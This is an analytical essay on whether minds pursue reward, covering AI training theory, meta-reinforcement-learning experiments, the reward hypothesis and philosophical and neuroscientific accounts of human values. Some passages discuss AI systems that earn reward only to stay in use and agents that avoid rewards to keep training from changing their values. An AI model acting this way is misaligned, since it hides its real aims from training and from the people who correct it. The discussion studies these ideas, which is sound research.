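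Later work on AI training makes Christiano's argument more precise. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), training favours a motive to the extent that the behaviour it produces gets that motive reinforced. A program could earn the highest possible score because it wants reward, because it wants something else in the long run and earns reward to stay in use, or because it has a patchwork of narrow motives that together produce the right behaviour. We therefore can't infer a program's motives from a high score. The patchwork resembles shard theory's picture of people, but it is weak in new situations, where a program may have no suitable narrow motive and still know what would be rewarded.

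*Physics of RL* (2026) models mathematically when thinking about reward would take over. In a simplified version, suppose a program thinks about reward in 1% of its attempts at a task, and succeeds in 90% of those attempts and 60% of the others. If each round of training changes how often the program uses each way of thinking in proportion to its success rate, the odds of thinking about reward start at 1 to 99, grow by half each round, and are better than even after 12 rounds. But if the program also gets better at the task, and after 5 rounds succeeds 90% of the time either way, thinking about reward levels off at about 7% of attempts.

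The model also predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, as long as thinking about reward helps and carries over well between tasks. Turner had made a similar suggestion in 2022, that tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets could all strengthen thoughts about reward, while each strengthens its own skills only narrowly. Nobody has yet tested the model's predictions in experiments.

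Motives such as wanting friends or respect apply across many situations, as wanting reward does. A person who already has these motives may gain little from thinking about reward as well, so the variety of human lives may not lead people to seek reward. Which motives they develop early could also matter. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) describes "rich-get-richer" effects, in which the strategies a program happens to try first influence what it finally learns.

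### The raspberry and the blueberry

Turner's reply to Christiano gave another example, in which an agent has received a reward of 1 for each raspberry it picked and has come to want raspberries. It then comes to a maze containing a blueberry that would bring a reward of 100. If the agent understands how reward changes it, it can predict that getting the blueberry would make it want blueberries and leave it with fewer raspberries. It therefore stays out of the maze, and the reward never changes it.

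Jacob Cannell, another participant in the discussion, called this a "bizarre combination" of abilities. An agent that can foresee how a reward will change it can also foresee the reward, so he argued that any sensible planner would go for the blueberry. He was willing to bet that EfficientZero, a program that plans with a learned model of its world, would do so, but he didn't report running the test.

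Someone else replied that a planner can foresee a reward and still rate the plan with its current learned values, as Byrnes's planner does. Suppose the agent expects to pick 20 raspberries if it stays out of the maze, but only 5 if it gets the blueberry and its tastes change. Ignoring any later blueberries, the two ways of rating the plans give these results:

| How the agent rates a plan | Get the blueberry | Stay out of the maze |
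|---|---|---|
| By the raspberries it wants now | 5 | 20 |
| By the reward it predicts | 105 | 20 |

Cannell is probably right about EfficientZero, because that program plans using predicted reward. But the example shows that a planner doesn't have to work that way, so his charge of inconsistency fails. Turner said he was only describing one way an agent could avoid a large reward, and that he didn't know when this would happen in practice.

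People seem to act sometimes on predicted reward, as when they order a dessert they have heard is delicious, and sometimes like Turner's agent, as when they avoid heroin because they don't want to become someone who lives for it. Cannell agreed that people avoid heroin, but thought they do so because pleasure is only one part of what they want. He suggested that their long-term planning aims more at "empowerment", roughly the power to affect their own future. If he is right, people aren't simply maximising the reward signal, but for a different reason than Turner's.

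On Hubinger and colleagues' account, an agent that loves raspberries might deliberately get the blueberry to protect its love of raspberries. Byrnes thought that whether this makes sense depends on what training changes. If training keeps or discards whole agents according to their total score, as natural selection roughly does, the raspberry-lover should score as highly as it can to survive. If training strengthens particular desires as it goes along, as the brain's reward circuitry does, the raspberry-lover should avoid rewards that would strengthen other desires. This helps explain why it makes sense for people to avoid temptation.

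It also means that people's values depend partly on what they think about those values. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model leaves out how reflection and deliberation affect an AI's motives. That omission would be especially serious in an account of people, who consider what kind of person they will become when they make resolutions and choose their company.

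### Do people pursue reward badly?

Seth Herd, who had studied dopamine and human decision-making, took the opposite view in an online discussion in October 2024, arguing that people do optimise for reward, but badly. He accepted that people sacrifice their lives for others and say they would refuse Nozick's experience machine. In his account, people make decisions by imagining a few vivid outcomes, predicting how rewarding each would be, and roughly averaging the results.

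For example, someone considering the machine might imagine their family in tears (−50), their own body in a tank (−10) and the joy of writing a great novel (+20). The average is about −13, so they refuse. But if the machine offered 10,000 days at +5 each, the total would be 50,000, and those three scenes would hardly affect it. On Herd's account, the person wants reward but has miscalculated it.

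Herd predicts that more rational and capable people will pursue reward more strictly, and that more sophisticated hedonists would enter the machine. Another participant objected that many highly capable people do the opposite when reward conflicts directly with what they hold most dear. A weak tendency of the kind Herd predicts wouldn't show that reward is everyone's real aim. If cleverer people were slightly more likely to prefer classical music to K-pop, we wouldn't conclude that K-pop fans were trying and failing to like classical music.

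Herd knew of no research that directly tests his view and was unsure how anyone would test it. The surveys on the experience machine offer a little evidence. Philosophers have presumably thought about the machine more than most people, yet they were about as reluctant to enter it as Weijers's first-year students. If careful thought led people towards reward, we might expect a larger gap. But the two surveys asked different questions, and practice at philosophy differs from the general capability Herd has in mind.

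People were more willing to enter in Weijers's version, where family and friends already have their own machines. This fits Herd's view better, because the change removes one of the most vivid unpleasant scenes. But it also means nobody would be left behind, which removes a reason for refusing that has nothing to do with the person's own reward. The result therefore doesn't show whether people refuse because they misjudge their own reward or because they care about others.

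Experimenters could separate them by asking participants to estimate how they would feel at each stage of life in the machine, then adding up the estimates and showing participants the total. Someone who had refused only because of a mistake in the arithmetic should then change their mind. If someone agreed with the total and still refused, that would be strong evidence against Herd.

Without such a test, his view risks explaining every choice, because he can attribute any refusal of reward to the vividness of some unpleasant scene. He also suggests that "fun" means frequent, strong bursts of dopamine, which fits badly with the evidence that dopamine tracks surprise and "wanting" more closely than pleasure. He may still be right about how people make decisions, since they do judge plans by a few vivid scenes, but someone who cared only about their children would also judge plans that way.

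### Swapping the levers

In the same discussion, the writer Gwern argued that Turner's claim fails even for the model-free methods to which he had limited it. Even if the training method has no model of the world, it can produce a network that does. His example is a *two-armed bandit*, a choice between two levers that pay out at different rates. (The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine.)

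Suppose pulling the left lever gives a reward of 1 and pulling the right lever gives 0. A simple network with no inputs learns to choose left 99% of the time. The experimenter then stops the training and swaps the levers. The network keeps choosing left because it has no way to detect the swap. Even if training resumes, it will try the right lever only about once in 100 pulls. In the simplest policy-gradient method, a reward of 0 produces no update, so the network learns nothing until it tries the right lever. Gwern agrees that this network does not aim at reward.

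A *recurrent network* has a memory that carries information from one step to the next. Gwern imagines training one on many swaps, using the same method but giving it the history of its rewards as an input. After a new swap, it chooses the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches to the other, even though its weights (the connection strengths that training adjusts) are frozen.

Five failures can be a sensible number to wait for. Suppose that the good lever now pays 75% of the time and the bad one 25%, and that the network starts out 99% sure that it has the good lever. A failure is three times as likely with the bad lever (75% against 25%), so each failure triples the odds that the levers have swapped:

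| Failures in a row | Odds of a swap | Probability of a swap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 3 to 99 | 3% |
| 2 | 9 to 99 | 8% |
| 3 | 27 to 99 | 21% |
| 4 | 81 to 99 | 45% |
| 5 | 243 to 99 | 71% |

After the fifth failure, a swap is more likely than not, so the other lever becomes the better choice.

A trained network can keep learning from reward after its weights are frozen. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained recurrent networks on 20,000 rounds of a game with two levers. Each round had 100 pulls and new payout rates. They then froze the weights and tested the networks on 300 new rounds. The networks still found the better lever, more efficiently than two standard algorithms designed for such problems. When the researchers removed the reward input, performance fell to chance.

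Another of their experiments used eleven levers. One gave a reward of 5 and nine gave 1. The last gave between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount indicated which lever gave 5. Choosing at random among the other ten would give 1.4 on average, while the informative lever averaged only 0.55. The trained network pulled the informative lever first, then the lever that gave 5 for the rest of the round. It gave up some immediate reward to get more later, which looks like aiming at reward.

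Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, offer another interpretation, in which reward gives the network information about what kind of situation it is in. They used two levers, one of which always gave a reward of 1 and the other 0, and allowed ten pulls. One network had a memory and received its last reward as an input. The researchers erased the other network's memory after each pull but, from the second pull onwards, gave it an input identifying the rewarding lever. Both networks guessed on the first pull and chose correctly on the other nine, for an average score of 9.5. The first network therefore seems to have remembered which lever gave the reward. Gwern makes the compatible point that a network given a reliable label for the good lever would learn to switch without experiencing any failures.

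The experiments show that the networks use reward as information, but not that they want it. A cook tastes the soup to decide whether to add salt, but may care only about whether the guests will enjoy it. Bandit tasks can't distinguish using reward from wanting it, because a lever has no outcome apart from its payout. Turner's test needs a task with some other outcome, such as finding cheese in a maze. Experimenters could then offer the trained network a choice between the cheese without the usual reward input and the reward input without the cheese.

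One failure suggests that such networks don't pursue reward in general. Alver and Precup cite a finding that a network trained to make a simulated ant walk forwards could not make it walk in the opposite direction when the task changed. The network may only have lacked the skill, but we would also expect this failure if it had learned to recognise and perform a few familiar tasks.

Gwern's example refutes the simple argument for Turner's conclusion that infers a trained mind ignores reward from the fact that its training method contains no plan for getting it. People also change what they do when something stops being rewarding, often after a few disappointments. This shows that they keep track of reward, as the recurrent network does, but it doesn't settle whether they want reward for its own sake.

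### Writing a goal as a reward

Some researchers think we can describe every goal as maximising the expected total of a single number, called reward, received over time. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed this as the *reward hypothesis*. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly when a goal can be described this way.

They describe a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, or between gambles on those histories. They proved that a reward function can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

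| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, you prefer one or are indifferent |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | If you prefer A to B, you still do when each carries the same chance of getting C instead |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |
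| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same event before two futures changes how strongly you prefer one of them only by a factor fixed by that event |

If preferences meet all five, we can calculate the value of any history one event at a time:

value of an event and the future after it = r(event) + γ(event) × value of that future

The last condition is easy to violate. Suppose someone planning two dinners wants variety, so pizza then curry is good, curry then pizza is equally good, and the same meal twice is bad. No fixed reward for each meal can represent this preference, because curry would need the higher reward to be the better choice after pizza, and pizza would need the higher reward to be the better choice after curry. The problem disappears if the reward can also depend on the previous meal. Other goals violate the conditions too, such as maximising one quantity while keeping the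 average of another above a limit.

People's choices often violate conditions like these. Bowling and colleagues reply that stating a goal is separate from the behaviour it produces, so someone could have a consistent goal and pursue it inconsistently.

That separation also limits what we can infer about motives from the theorem. Suppose a mother would give up any amount of pleasure to prevent even a small injury to her son, and her preferences meet all five conditions. The theorem guarantees a reward function that represents those preferences, with a high number whenever her son is safe. But we derived that number from what she already prefers, so it need not correspond to any signal in her brain, and she need not care about it. She may maximise the theorem's reward while getting far less of her brain's reward signal than she could have had.

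## What plays the part of reward in people: the philosophical proposals to 2026

If a reward function can describe a mother's preferences without corresponding to any signal in her brain, it is unclear what "reward" should refer to in a person. De Font-Reaulx calls this the *puzzle of reward*. Reward is supposed to be both what the brain learns from and what the person pursues. The brain could learn from the taste of sugar, but few people live for that taste. Many parents do live for their children's happiness, though it is hard to see how genes could build a detector for it.

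### Food, sex and injury

*Nativism* is the view that reward is the brain's innate response to a fixed set of things, such as high-calorie food, sex and bodily harm. Other things, such as a $20 note or the sound that came before the mouse's cheese, gain value by predicting these. This view fits the temporal-difference rule well because learning by that rule requires a stable signal.

De Font-Reaulx objects that nativism makes love and science mere means to innate rewards, which is also a familiar objection to psychological hedonism. De Font-Reaulx also argues that if people seek the reward signal itself, the best possible life is spent pressing a button that triggers it. Yet people regard compulsive phone scrolling as a problem, and they can sometimes stop when they think about it.

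A nativist can reply that people disapprove of scrolling because they expect other activities to be more rewarding. The list of innate rewards may also be longer than food, sex and injury. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) cites evidence that very young children seek closeness and shared attention with adults in every culture studied, and that they are often curious when they have nothing else to gain. If company and discovery are innately rewarding, love and science don't have to be indirect ways of getting food.

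Rigoli also describes a 2005 experiment that tested whether animals want the things they have learned to want only as a means to something else. Parkinson and colleagues taught rats that a cue came before sugar water, then gave them the sugar water together with a chemical that made them sick. The rats could then press a lever that produced the cue but no sugar water. If they had wanted the cue only as a sign of sugar water, they should have ignored the lever, but they pressed it.

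Rigoli concludes that the cue had become valuable in itself. A simple temporal-difference learner would also press the lever, because making the sugar repulsive doesn't change the value the learner has already stored for the cue. That value would probably fade if the cue kept appearing with nothing after it, but while the value lasted, the rats weren't using the cue as a means to sugar.

Nativism leads to reward maximisation only if we add the textbook assumption that the reward signal is also the goal. Byrnes and Turner accept that innate circuitry produces the signal that teaches people, but deny that most people mainly want that signal. De Font-Reaulx's two objections don't affect this position.

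### Reaching a goal

Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, point out that a program playing a video game receives its score from the game, but people receive no such score from their environment. The taste of an apple is only a sensation until the brain gives it a value. They propose that people adopt goals, and that reward measures progress towards those goals. This extends Keramati and Gutkin's rule for thirst to goals such as financial security, health or being a good person.

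A school student who decides to become a lawyer, for example, finds passing her exams rewarding because it brings her closer to that goal. To choose that career, she doesn't have to work out which of countless possible futures would be most rewarding. Juechems and Summerfield also cite a study of taxi drivers who tended to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even on busy days when they could have earned more by staying out. They accept that people do some things just because they like them, such as taking an extra bite of dessert when full.

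Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, define reward as a signal of how well someone is doing relative to their current goal. They give the example of Bruce Bogtrotter in Roald Dahl's *Matilda*, who happily steals a slice of chocolate cake and then feels sick when his headmistress forces him to eat a whole one. When the other children start cheering him on, his goal changes, and he finishes the same cake with new energy.

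Experiments show that people can learn from an arbitrary goal much as they learn from points. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2026) asked people to work out which of three keys went with each of six pictures, with each picture appearing 12 times in a block. In some blocks, a correct answer earned "+1" and a wrong one "+0". In the others, the feedback was one of two abstract images, and participants found out before each picture which image was the goal.

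The 54 participants in the first experiment did better with points than with goal images. Even when a block had only one goal image, the gap in accuracy was probably between 3 and 10 percentage points. They did worse as the number of goal images in a block increased from one to four, although only one mattered on each trial. They identified the goal images about as reliably as the points, so their worse performance wasn't caused by failing to recognise the goals.

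The second experiment, with 51 participants, used simple shapes as goal images. In some blocks, a single feature identified the goals, such as being filled in. In others, participants had to consider shape, colour and filling together. They learned better when one feature was enough, although both kinds of block had the same number of goal images and showed them equally often. Molinaro and Collins suggest that people first hold a goal in mind deliberately, then reduce it to a simple rule that they can apply automatically. If so, people can learn a new reward function, at least for a task, within about an hour of practice.

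Brain scans suggest that this learning uses some of the same machinery as ordinary reward. *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes* reports that unfamiliar images produced reward-like signals in dopamine circuits when they served as goals. In *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019) asked people sometimes to pick the best option and sometimes the worst. An option's fit with the current goal explained people's choices and brain activity better than its reward value did. Earlier studies had asked only for the best option, so their results couldn't separate goal fit from reward.

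But probably no one in these experiments came to care about the abstract images. Rigoli points out that people who follow an experimenter's instructions may see success only as a way to feel capable, avoid boredom or win the experimenter's approval. They might have used the goal image only to learn whether they had succeeded, just as the recurrent network used a payout to learn which lever was good. So the experiments show that almost anything can serve as a teaching signal, but they don't show that people want it for its own sake.

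The goal-based view also has trouble explaining where goals come from. If people choose goals because they expect them to be rewarding, and reward is progress towards a goal, the explanation is circular. De Font-Reaulx makes this objection, and Juechems and Summerfield admit they don't know how people arrive at their goals. Molinaro and Collins suggest that people copy goals from others and prefer tasks at which they are improving. People do tend to choose harder tasks as they master easier ones. But copying doesn't explain where the other person's goal came from. And if improvement is rewarding whatever the task, this is presumably an innate reward, so the goal-based view seems to need nativism to explain people's first goals.

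If reaching any adopted goal is rewarding, people's values will rarely be misaligned with what rewards them. But this doesn't make people reward maximisers. Suppose adopting a goal takes no effort, and touching every lamp post in the street brings as much reward as spending an hour helping a child learn to read. Someone who only wanted reward would choose whichever goal was easier. People sometimes add a finished task to a list just to cross it off, but most care which goals they reach.

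### A pleasant signal from an electrode

People sometimes say that they thought they wanted something until they tried it. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, take such remarks literally. They think that people have beliefs about their own values and that reward is the evidence for these beliefs.

Their example is someone eating escamoles, a Mexican dish, for the first time. The taste is rewarding, so they conclude that escamoles are good. Then they learn that escamoles are ant larvae, feel disgusted and lower their estimate of the dish. When someone tells them it is very healthy, they raise their estimate again without any new reward signal, because they already value health. Later they reflect that eating insects automatically disgusts people, so their disgust is weak evidence of what they really value. They undo some of the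 earlier reduction, though they may still feel some disgust.

De Font-Reaulx's *evidentialism* is similar. He compares reward to the light that reaches our eyes from a distant tree. We use the light to judge how far away the tree is, but our judgement is about the tree, not the light. He thinks the brain likewise uses reward signals to estimate a quantity he calls *basic value*, which is what the person is really pursuing. This solves the puzzle because the signal drives learning, while basic value is the goal.

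The estimate is an average over the possibilities:

estimated value = sum of (probability of each possibility × basic value if it is true)

Suppose you hear an unfamiliar piece of music. There is a 50% chance that listening to it has a basic value of 10 and a 50% chance that it has none, so your estimate is 5. A valuable piece triggers a pleasant signal 80% of the time, and a worthless one 20% of the time. But someone may also have switched on an electrode that always triggers the signal. If you then feel the signal, your new estimate depends on what you believe about the electrode:

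| Your belief about the electrode | Chance of the signal if the music is valuable | Chance of the signal if it is worthless | Chance that the music is valuable, given the signal | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is off | 80% | 20% | 80% | 8 |
| It is equally likely to be on or off | 90% | 60% | 60% | 6 |
| It is on | 100% | 100% | 50% | 5 |

The last row follows from Bayes' rule, because (0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) is 0.5. The signal would have occurred whether or not the music was valuable, so it is no evidence either way. Likewise, wet grass isn't evidence of rain if you know the sprinkler was on. The simple temporal-difference learner would raise its estimate by the same amount in all three cases, because its update doesn't depend on where the signal came from.

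On this view, a rational person has no reason to wirehead, because doing so would be like jamming a car's fuel gauge at "full". They don't maximise reward, but their refusal isn't a failure to learn from it. The view fits people's answers about the experience machine quite well.

Evidentialism fits addiction less well. The woman with the thalamic electrode was turning the dial herself, so she knew exactly where her sensations came from, but she kept going for two years. De Font-Reaulx compares artificial reward to an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know how it works. But people who know that two lines are equally long don't usually act as though one is longer, whereas many addicted people keep taking a drug after concluding that it is bad for them. Evidentialism therefore seems to explain how people reflect on what they want better than it explains "wanting", though the brain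 may use reward in both ways.

### What is the evidence about?

Wentworth and Lorell treat reward signals as evidence about a person's values, but they do not think those values are an object somewhere in the brain. In a sequel, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, they argue that a person's values are real to the extent that assuming a consistent set of values makes the person's reward signals easier to describe and predict. If the signals don't form such a pattern, the person has no values of this kind. They compare the signals to a television showing a computer-generated object. The object doesn't exist outside the picture, but viewers can still notice a scratch on it and predict that the scratch will be there later.

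The rats that suddenly wanted salt illustrate the idea. The description that they always valued a normal sodium level fits both their earlier dislike of salt and their later liking for it. On this account, that description is a better guide to what they valued than one in which their values changed, because it is simpler.

The comparison is less helpful when people disagree about which signals to trust. Wentworth and Lorell regard the rush from a drug as a fault in the television rather than information about the person's values. A commenter replied that some people just think the drug is great. Such a person could say that the rush shows what they truly value, while someone else could call it a malfunction, and the signals alone don't settle who is right.

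Another commenter imagined a young child who comes to feel good about doing their duty because their friends admire hard work. With different parents, the same child might have learned to feel good about solving puzzles. If reward only provides evidence of values the child already has, it is hard to say which version of the child has discovered their true values. It seems more natural to say that reward helped create different values in each case, as Byrnes and shard theory propose.

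De Font-Reaulx defines basic value as whatever motivates people more strongly the more of it they expect. He gives the example of Kurt, who tries to maximise holiness. Kurt's beliefs about what is holy can explain everything he does, even if nothing is holy. Evidentialism therefore doesn't require objective facts about what is valuable. But this leaves it unclear what would make Kurt's estimates right or wrong, and unless we know that, we can't say that a signal has misled him.

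This matters because some signals may be wrong in the same direction every time. Suppose a meal has a basic value of 1, and its signal is 0 half the time and 2 the other half. The signals average 1, so over many meals the learner's estimate will approach 1. But suppose a sugary drink has a basic value of −1 and always gives a signal of 2. The estimate will approach 2, and more drinks won't correct it. De Font-Reaulx acknowledges this problem with a similar example, in which the person's real aim is healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar.

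Other information can correct the estimate. In another of his examples, someone wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less. But the calorie count has this effect only if they already care about their health or weight, and they presumably learned to care from other signals, such as the misery of being ill or the approval of friends. If so, a "misleading" signal may just be one that conflicts with most of a person's other signals.

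Treating reward as evidence doesn't by itself refute the view that people maximise reward. One commenter on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* accepted that the brain uses reward as evidence, but only of where to find more reward. The commenter thought the brain as a whole roughly maximises reward, while the conscious person is a planner with different aims, who might even go on hunger strike. On that account, the person is misaligned with their own brain. Defenders of the evidential view can avoid this conclusion only by assuming the point in dispute, that the brain is estimating something other than future reward.

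### Marge tries frog legs

The philosopher Chandra Sripada's *valuationism* (2025), as de Font-Reaulx describes it, is the view that minds contain simple representations of expected value, which steer behaviour and don't require concepts. These representations are much like the value function in reinforcement learning. Valuationism is compatible with their being estimates of future reward, in which case people pursue reward with some errors, or estimates of basic value, in which case people pursue something else.

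Philosophers also disagree about which part of the reward system to identify with desire. Arpaly and Schroeder (2014) proposed that to want something for its own sake is to have a reward system that treats it as a reward, so that getting it triggers learning. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, thinks desire is instead the system's expectation of reward. He imagines Marge, who is sure she will hate frog legs, tries them to please her host, and loves them. Arpaly and Schroeder's definition seems to imply that Marge wanted frog legs all along. On Pober's definition, she came to want them once she had tasted them, which is closer to how people normally talk.

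Pober reads the evidence on addiction as showing that the brain keeps predicting more reward from the drug than the drug delivers. On his theory, the person really does want the drug as much as that prediction suggests, while on Arpaly and Schroeder's, the exaggerated prediction is not part of the desire. Arpaly and Schroeder's definition also leaves little room for values to diverge from reward circuitry, because it makes people's basic desires depend on what that circuitry rewards. On Pober's definition, values and circuitry diverge whenever the prediction is wrong.

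### Meat or dairy?

In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) argues that neither rewards nor estimates of future reward capture everything a person values. Aronowitz imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish home and later became an atheist. Masha no longer believes that mixing meat and dairy is wrong, but when she plans lunch, she still asks whether to have meat or dairy, not whether to have something spicy. Aronowitz thinks some of Masha's old values survive in the way she divides up her options.

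One could reply that such divisions merely reflect what a person values. For an ideal planner, this would be true, because it could choose the most useful division using this formula:

value of a division = value of the best plan made with it − cost of using it

Aronowitz's example is Hamza, who wants to protect birds and is buying windows. He compares single and double glazing, although he knows that a visible coating matters more. Suppose that choosing by glazing saves 2 birds a year and choosing by coating saves 10, and that the effort of comparing windows is as bad as losing 1 bird in the first case and 2 in the second. The net benefit is then 1 bird for glazing and 8 for coating, so an ideal planner who cared about birds would think about coatings.

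People don't choose their divisions like this. In one study Aronowitz cites, participants watched a video and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when someone changed direction, apparently because French tends to use a new verb at that point. Language, upbringing and past beliefs influence which questions people ask, so we can't work out their divisions from what they currently find rewarding.

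Aronowitz concludes that Masha and Hamza are both ambivalent, and that Hamza cares about birds when he compares options but not in how he sets the options up. Hamza's ambivalence seems doubtful. If he immediately chose coated windows when someone reminded him, we would normally say that he cared about birds and had failed to think of something. If he shrugged, Aronowitz's description would fit better. Masha's question might also be a habit, like taking the old route to work. Aronowitz knows of no experiments on whether people's past values survive in how they divide up their options.

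The argument does suggest that people can miss out on a very rewarding option because they never ask the question that would bring it to mind. They could still be maximising reward, but badly. But if Aronowitz is right that the questions themselves express values, some of what people care about is not an estimate of reward, and better estimates would not bring their values into line with reward.

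### Keeping options open

*On the possibility of deep alignment* (Kiefer, 2025) argues, more radically, that living things maximise *entropy* within limits rather than reward. Entropy measures how widely something is spread over its possible states. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0, and a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The limits come from the organism's structure, including its body and what its brain has learned. Kiefer draws on the *free-energy principle*, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Free energy here is an energy term minus an entropy term, so an organism can reduce it by staying within its limits and varying its behaviour as much as they allow.

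One of Kiefer's examples is empowerment, the quantity that Cannell thought people's long-term planning aims at. A standard formula for it is:

empowerment = entropy of outcomes − entropy of outcomes once the action is known

The first term is high when many things could happen, and the second is low when the agent controls which of them does. Strictly, empowerment is the highest value the agent could reach by varying how often it takes each action. These simple cases show how it works:

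| Situation | Entropy of outcomes | Entropy once the action is known | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two doors, each leading to a different friend's house | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Two doors, each leading to either house at random | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| A button that always gives the same pleasure | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that wanted empowerment would therefore avoid spending its life pressing the button, however pleasant it was. This is a simple explanation of why people refuse to wirehead, and it may also explain some of their love of variety. If people work this way, they are not reward maximisers, and the reward signal was never the standard for their values.

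But two doors leading to different prisons would also score 1 bit. To explain why people prefer their friends' houses, the theory has to rely on the limits, which Kiefer says play a "reward-like role". Those limits would have to make people avoid prison and seek friendship, and we would still need to know whether people want their friends or the signal their friends produce.

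## Whether kindness comes from the reward function itself: proposals of 2024 to 2026

People might prefer a friend's house to a prison because company is innately rewarding. Since 2024, Byrnes has been developing a detailed version of this idea, in which innate circuits respond to what a person believes about other people's feelings. If he is right, kindness may come more from an unusual reward function than from misalignment with the brain's reward circuitry. He wants to know what reward function could make a future AI kind, and he takes people as evidence that one is possible.

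### A spider behind the sofa

Nearly all the reward functions that AI researchers write about depend only on outward behaviour and the state of the world, according to *Reward Function Design*. Byrnes calls these rewards "behaviorist", and this section calls them *behaviour-based*. One obvious weakness is that punishing someone for lying looks the same from outside as punishing them for getting caught. A *thought-based* reward also depends on what the learner is thinking. For example, if you realise that a confusing remark an hour ago was a compliment, you feel good at once, although nothing around you has changed.

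*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) explains the difference with the example of a spider. Genes can build a crude detector for a big spider in view, but not for one out of sight. Suppose that seeing the spider gives a reward of −4 and the effort of leaving the room gives −1. A thought-based reward function also gives −3 for believing that an unseen spider is near.

| What you do | Reward depends only on sight | Reward also depends on belief |
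|---|---|---|
| Keep looking at the spider | −4 | −4 |
| Shut your eyes | 0 | −3 |
| Leave the room | −1 | −1 |

If the reward depends only on seeing the spider, shutting your eyes is the best response, even though the spider is still there. If it also depends on believing the spider is there, leaving is better, because shutting your eyes doesn't change that belief.

Fear of visible spiders would spread at first to unseen ones, because the two situations are so similar, but it would fade if the reward function punished only the sight of a spider. Suppose the thought of an unseen spider starts with a value of −4. Shutting your eyes brings a reward of 0, so the prediction error is 0 − (−4) = 4. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value rises to −2, then −1, then −0.5, and you learn that unseen spiders are fine. If believing that a spider is there itself brings a reward of −3, the value settles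 at −3 and the fear remains.

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes how the brain could link innate reactions to learned concepts. A crude detector in the brainstem responds to a skittering shape and makes you jittery. Another part of the brain learns to predict this reaction from your thoughts, such as the word "spider" or the idea of a dark corner in the basement. The predictor can later set off the reaction without the detector, for instance when someone tells you there's a spider behind you. The proposal fits the limits on what genes can specify, because the genes supply the detector while the concept of a spider is learned.

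Byrnes is very confident about this part of his account. But thought-based rewards don't necessarily make people kind. Curiosity is also a thought-based reward, and curious people can be cruel.

### Feeling bad for Zoe

Byrnes's account of kindness is more speculative. It goes roughly like this:

1. Innate detectors respond to another person's face, voice or touch, and draw your attention to that person, Zoe.
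2. For a fraction of a second, your attention shifts away from your own bodily feelings.
3. Any feeling you have in mind at that moment is therefore probably Zoe's. If she looks stressed, you have the idea of stress in mind.
4. Predictors that learned from your own feelings respond to this idea, which tells the innate circuits how Zoe seems to feel.
5. The circuits deliver positive or negative reward, depending on whether you regard Zoe as a friend or an enemy.

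The strength of the reward also depends on how important the encounter feels, which Byrnes connects with a brief rise in physical arousal. A simplified formula would be:

social reward = friend (+1) or enemy (−1) × importance × how the other person seems to feel

Suppose that someone seems to be in distress, at −3:

| Who is in distress | Friend or enemy | Importance | Your reward |
|---|---|---|---|
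| A close friend | +1 | 2 | −6 |
| A friendly stranger | +1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| A hated rival | −1 | 2 | +6 |

Byrnes calls the reward we get from our friends' feelings *Sympathy Reward*. The same circuit produces spite towards enemies.

In Byrnes's account, the credit for the reward goes to the idea of a happy friend. This makes people want their friends to be happy, and the reward function maintains that desire. People therefore need not be helping their friends in order to get the reward.

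However, Sympathy Reward also encourages people to look away. They can avoid the unpleasant feeling by thinking about something else, deciding that the sufferer is unimportant or an enemy, or persuading themselves that the sufferer is fine. Most of the low-empathy students in Batson's experiment left when they could. Byrnes thinks the real puzzle is why people don't always look away. He suggests that anxiety holds their attention, that love and interest in other people play a part, and that they like to think of themselves as compassionate.

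Sympathy alone would also lead to strange morals, since it gives people a reason to force an unhappy person into an experience machine or slip an antidepressant into their drink. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes worries that an AI with only a sympathy reward might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. He thinks people mostly reject such ideas because they also care about approval.

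### From eye contact to pride

Byrnes uses the term *Approval Reward* for what the same circuit does when the other person is thinking about you. When Ahmed looks you in the eye, your innate detectors respond strongly, and he is almost certainly thinking about you. If he seems pleased, you get a reward, and your brain credits it to the idea of Ahmed being pleased with you. After many such moments, you come to want people to like you.

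The circuit responds to thoughts, so imagining approval brings a faint reward too. If your friends like baggy jeans, you can enjoy wearing yours when you're alone by imagining their approval. Byrnes guesses that some people do something like this 10,000 times a day, often without noticing, though no one has measured it. He also guesses that we sometimes call the resulting feeling pride.

Pride could explain why people follow norms when nobody is watching. Someone whose friends admire honesty can feel good about telling a stranger the truth, even if the friends will never hear about it. Pride could also help with long plans, since a person saving for a car may enjoy being sensible with money months before they can buy it. People even care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, although a cartoon character can't praise them.

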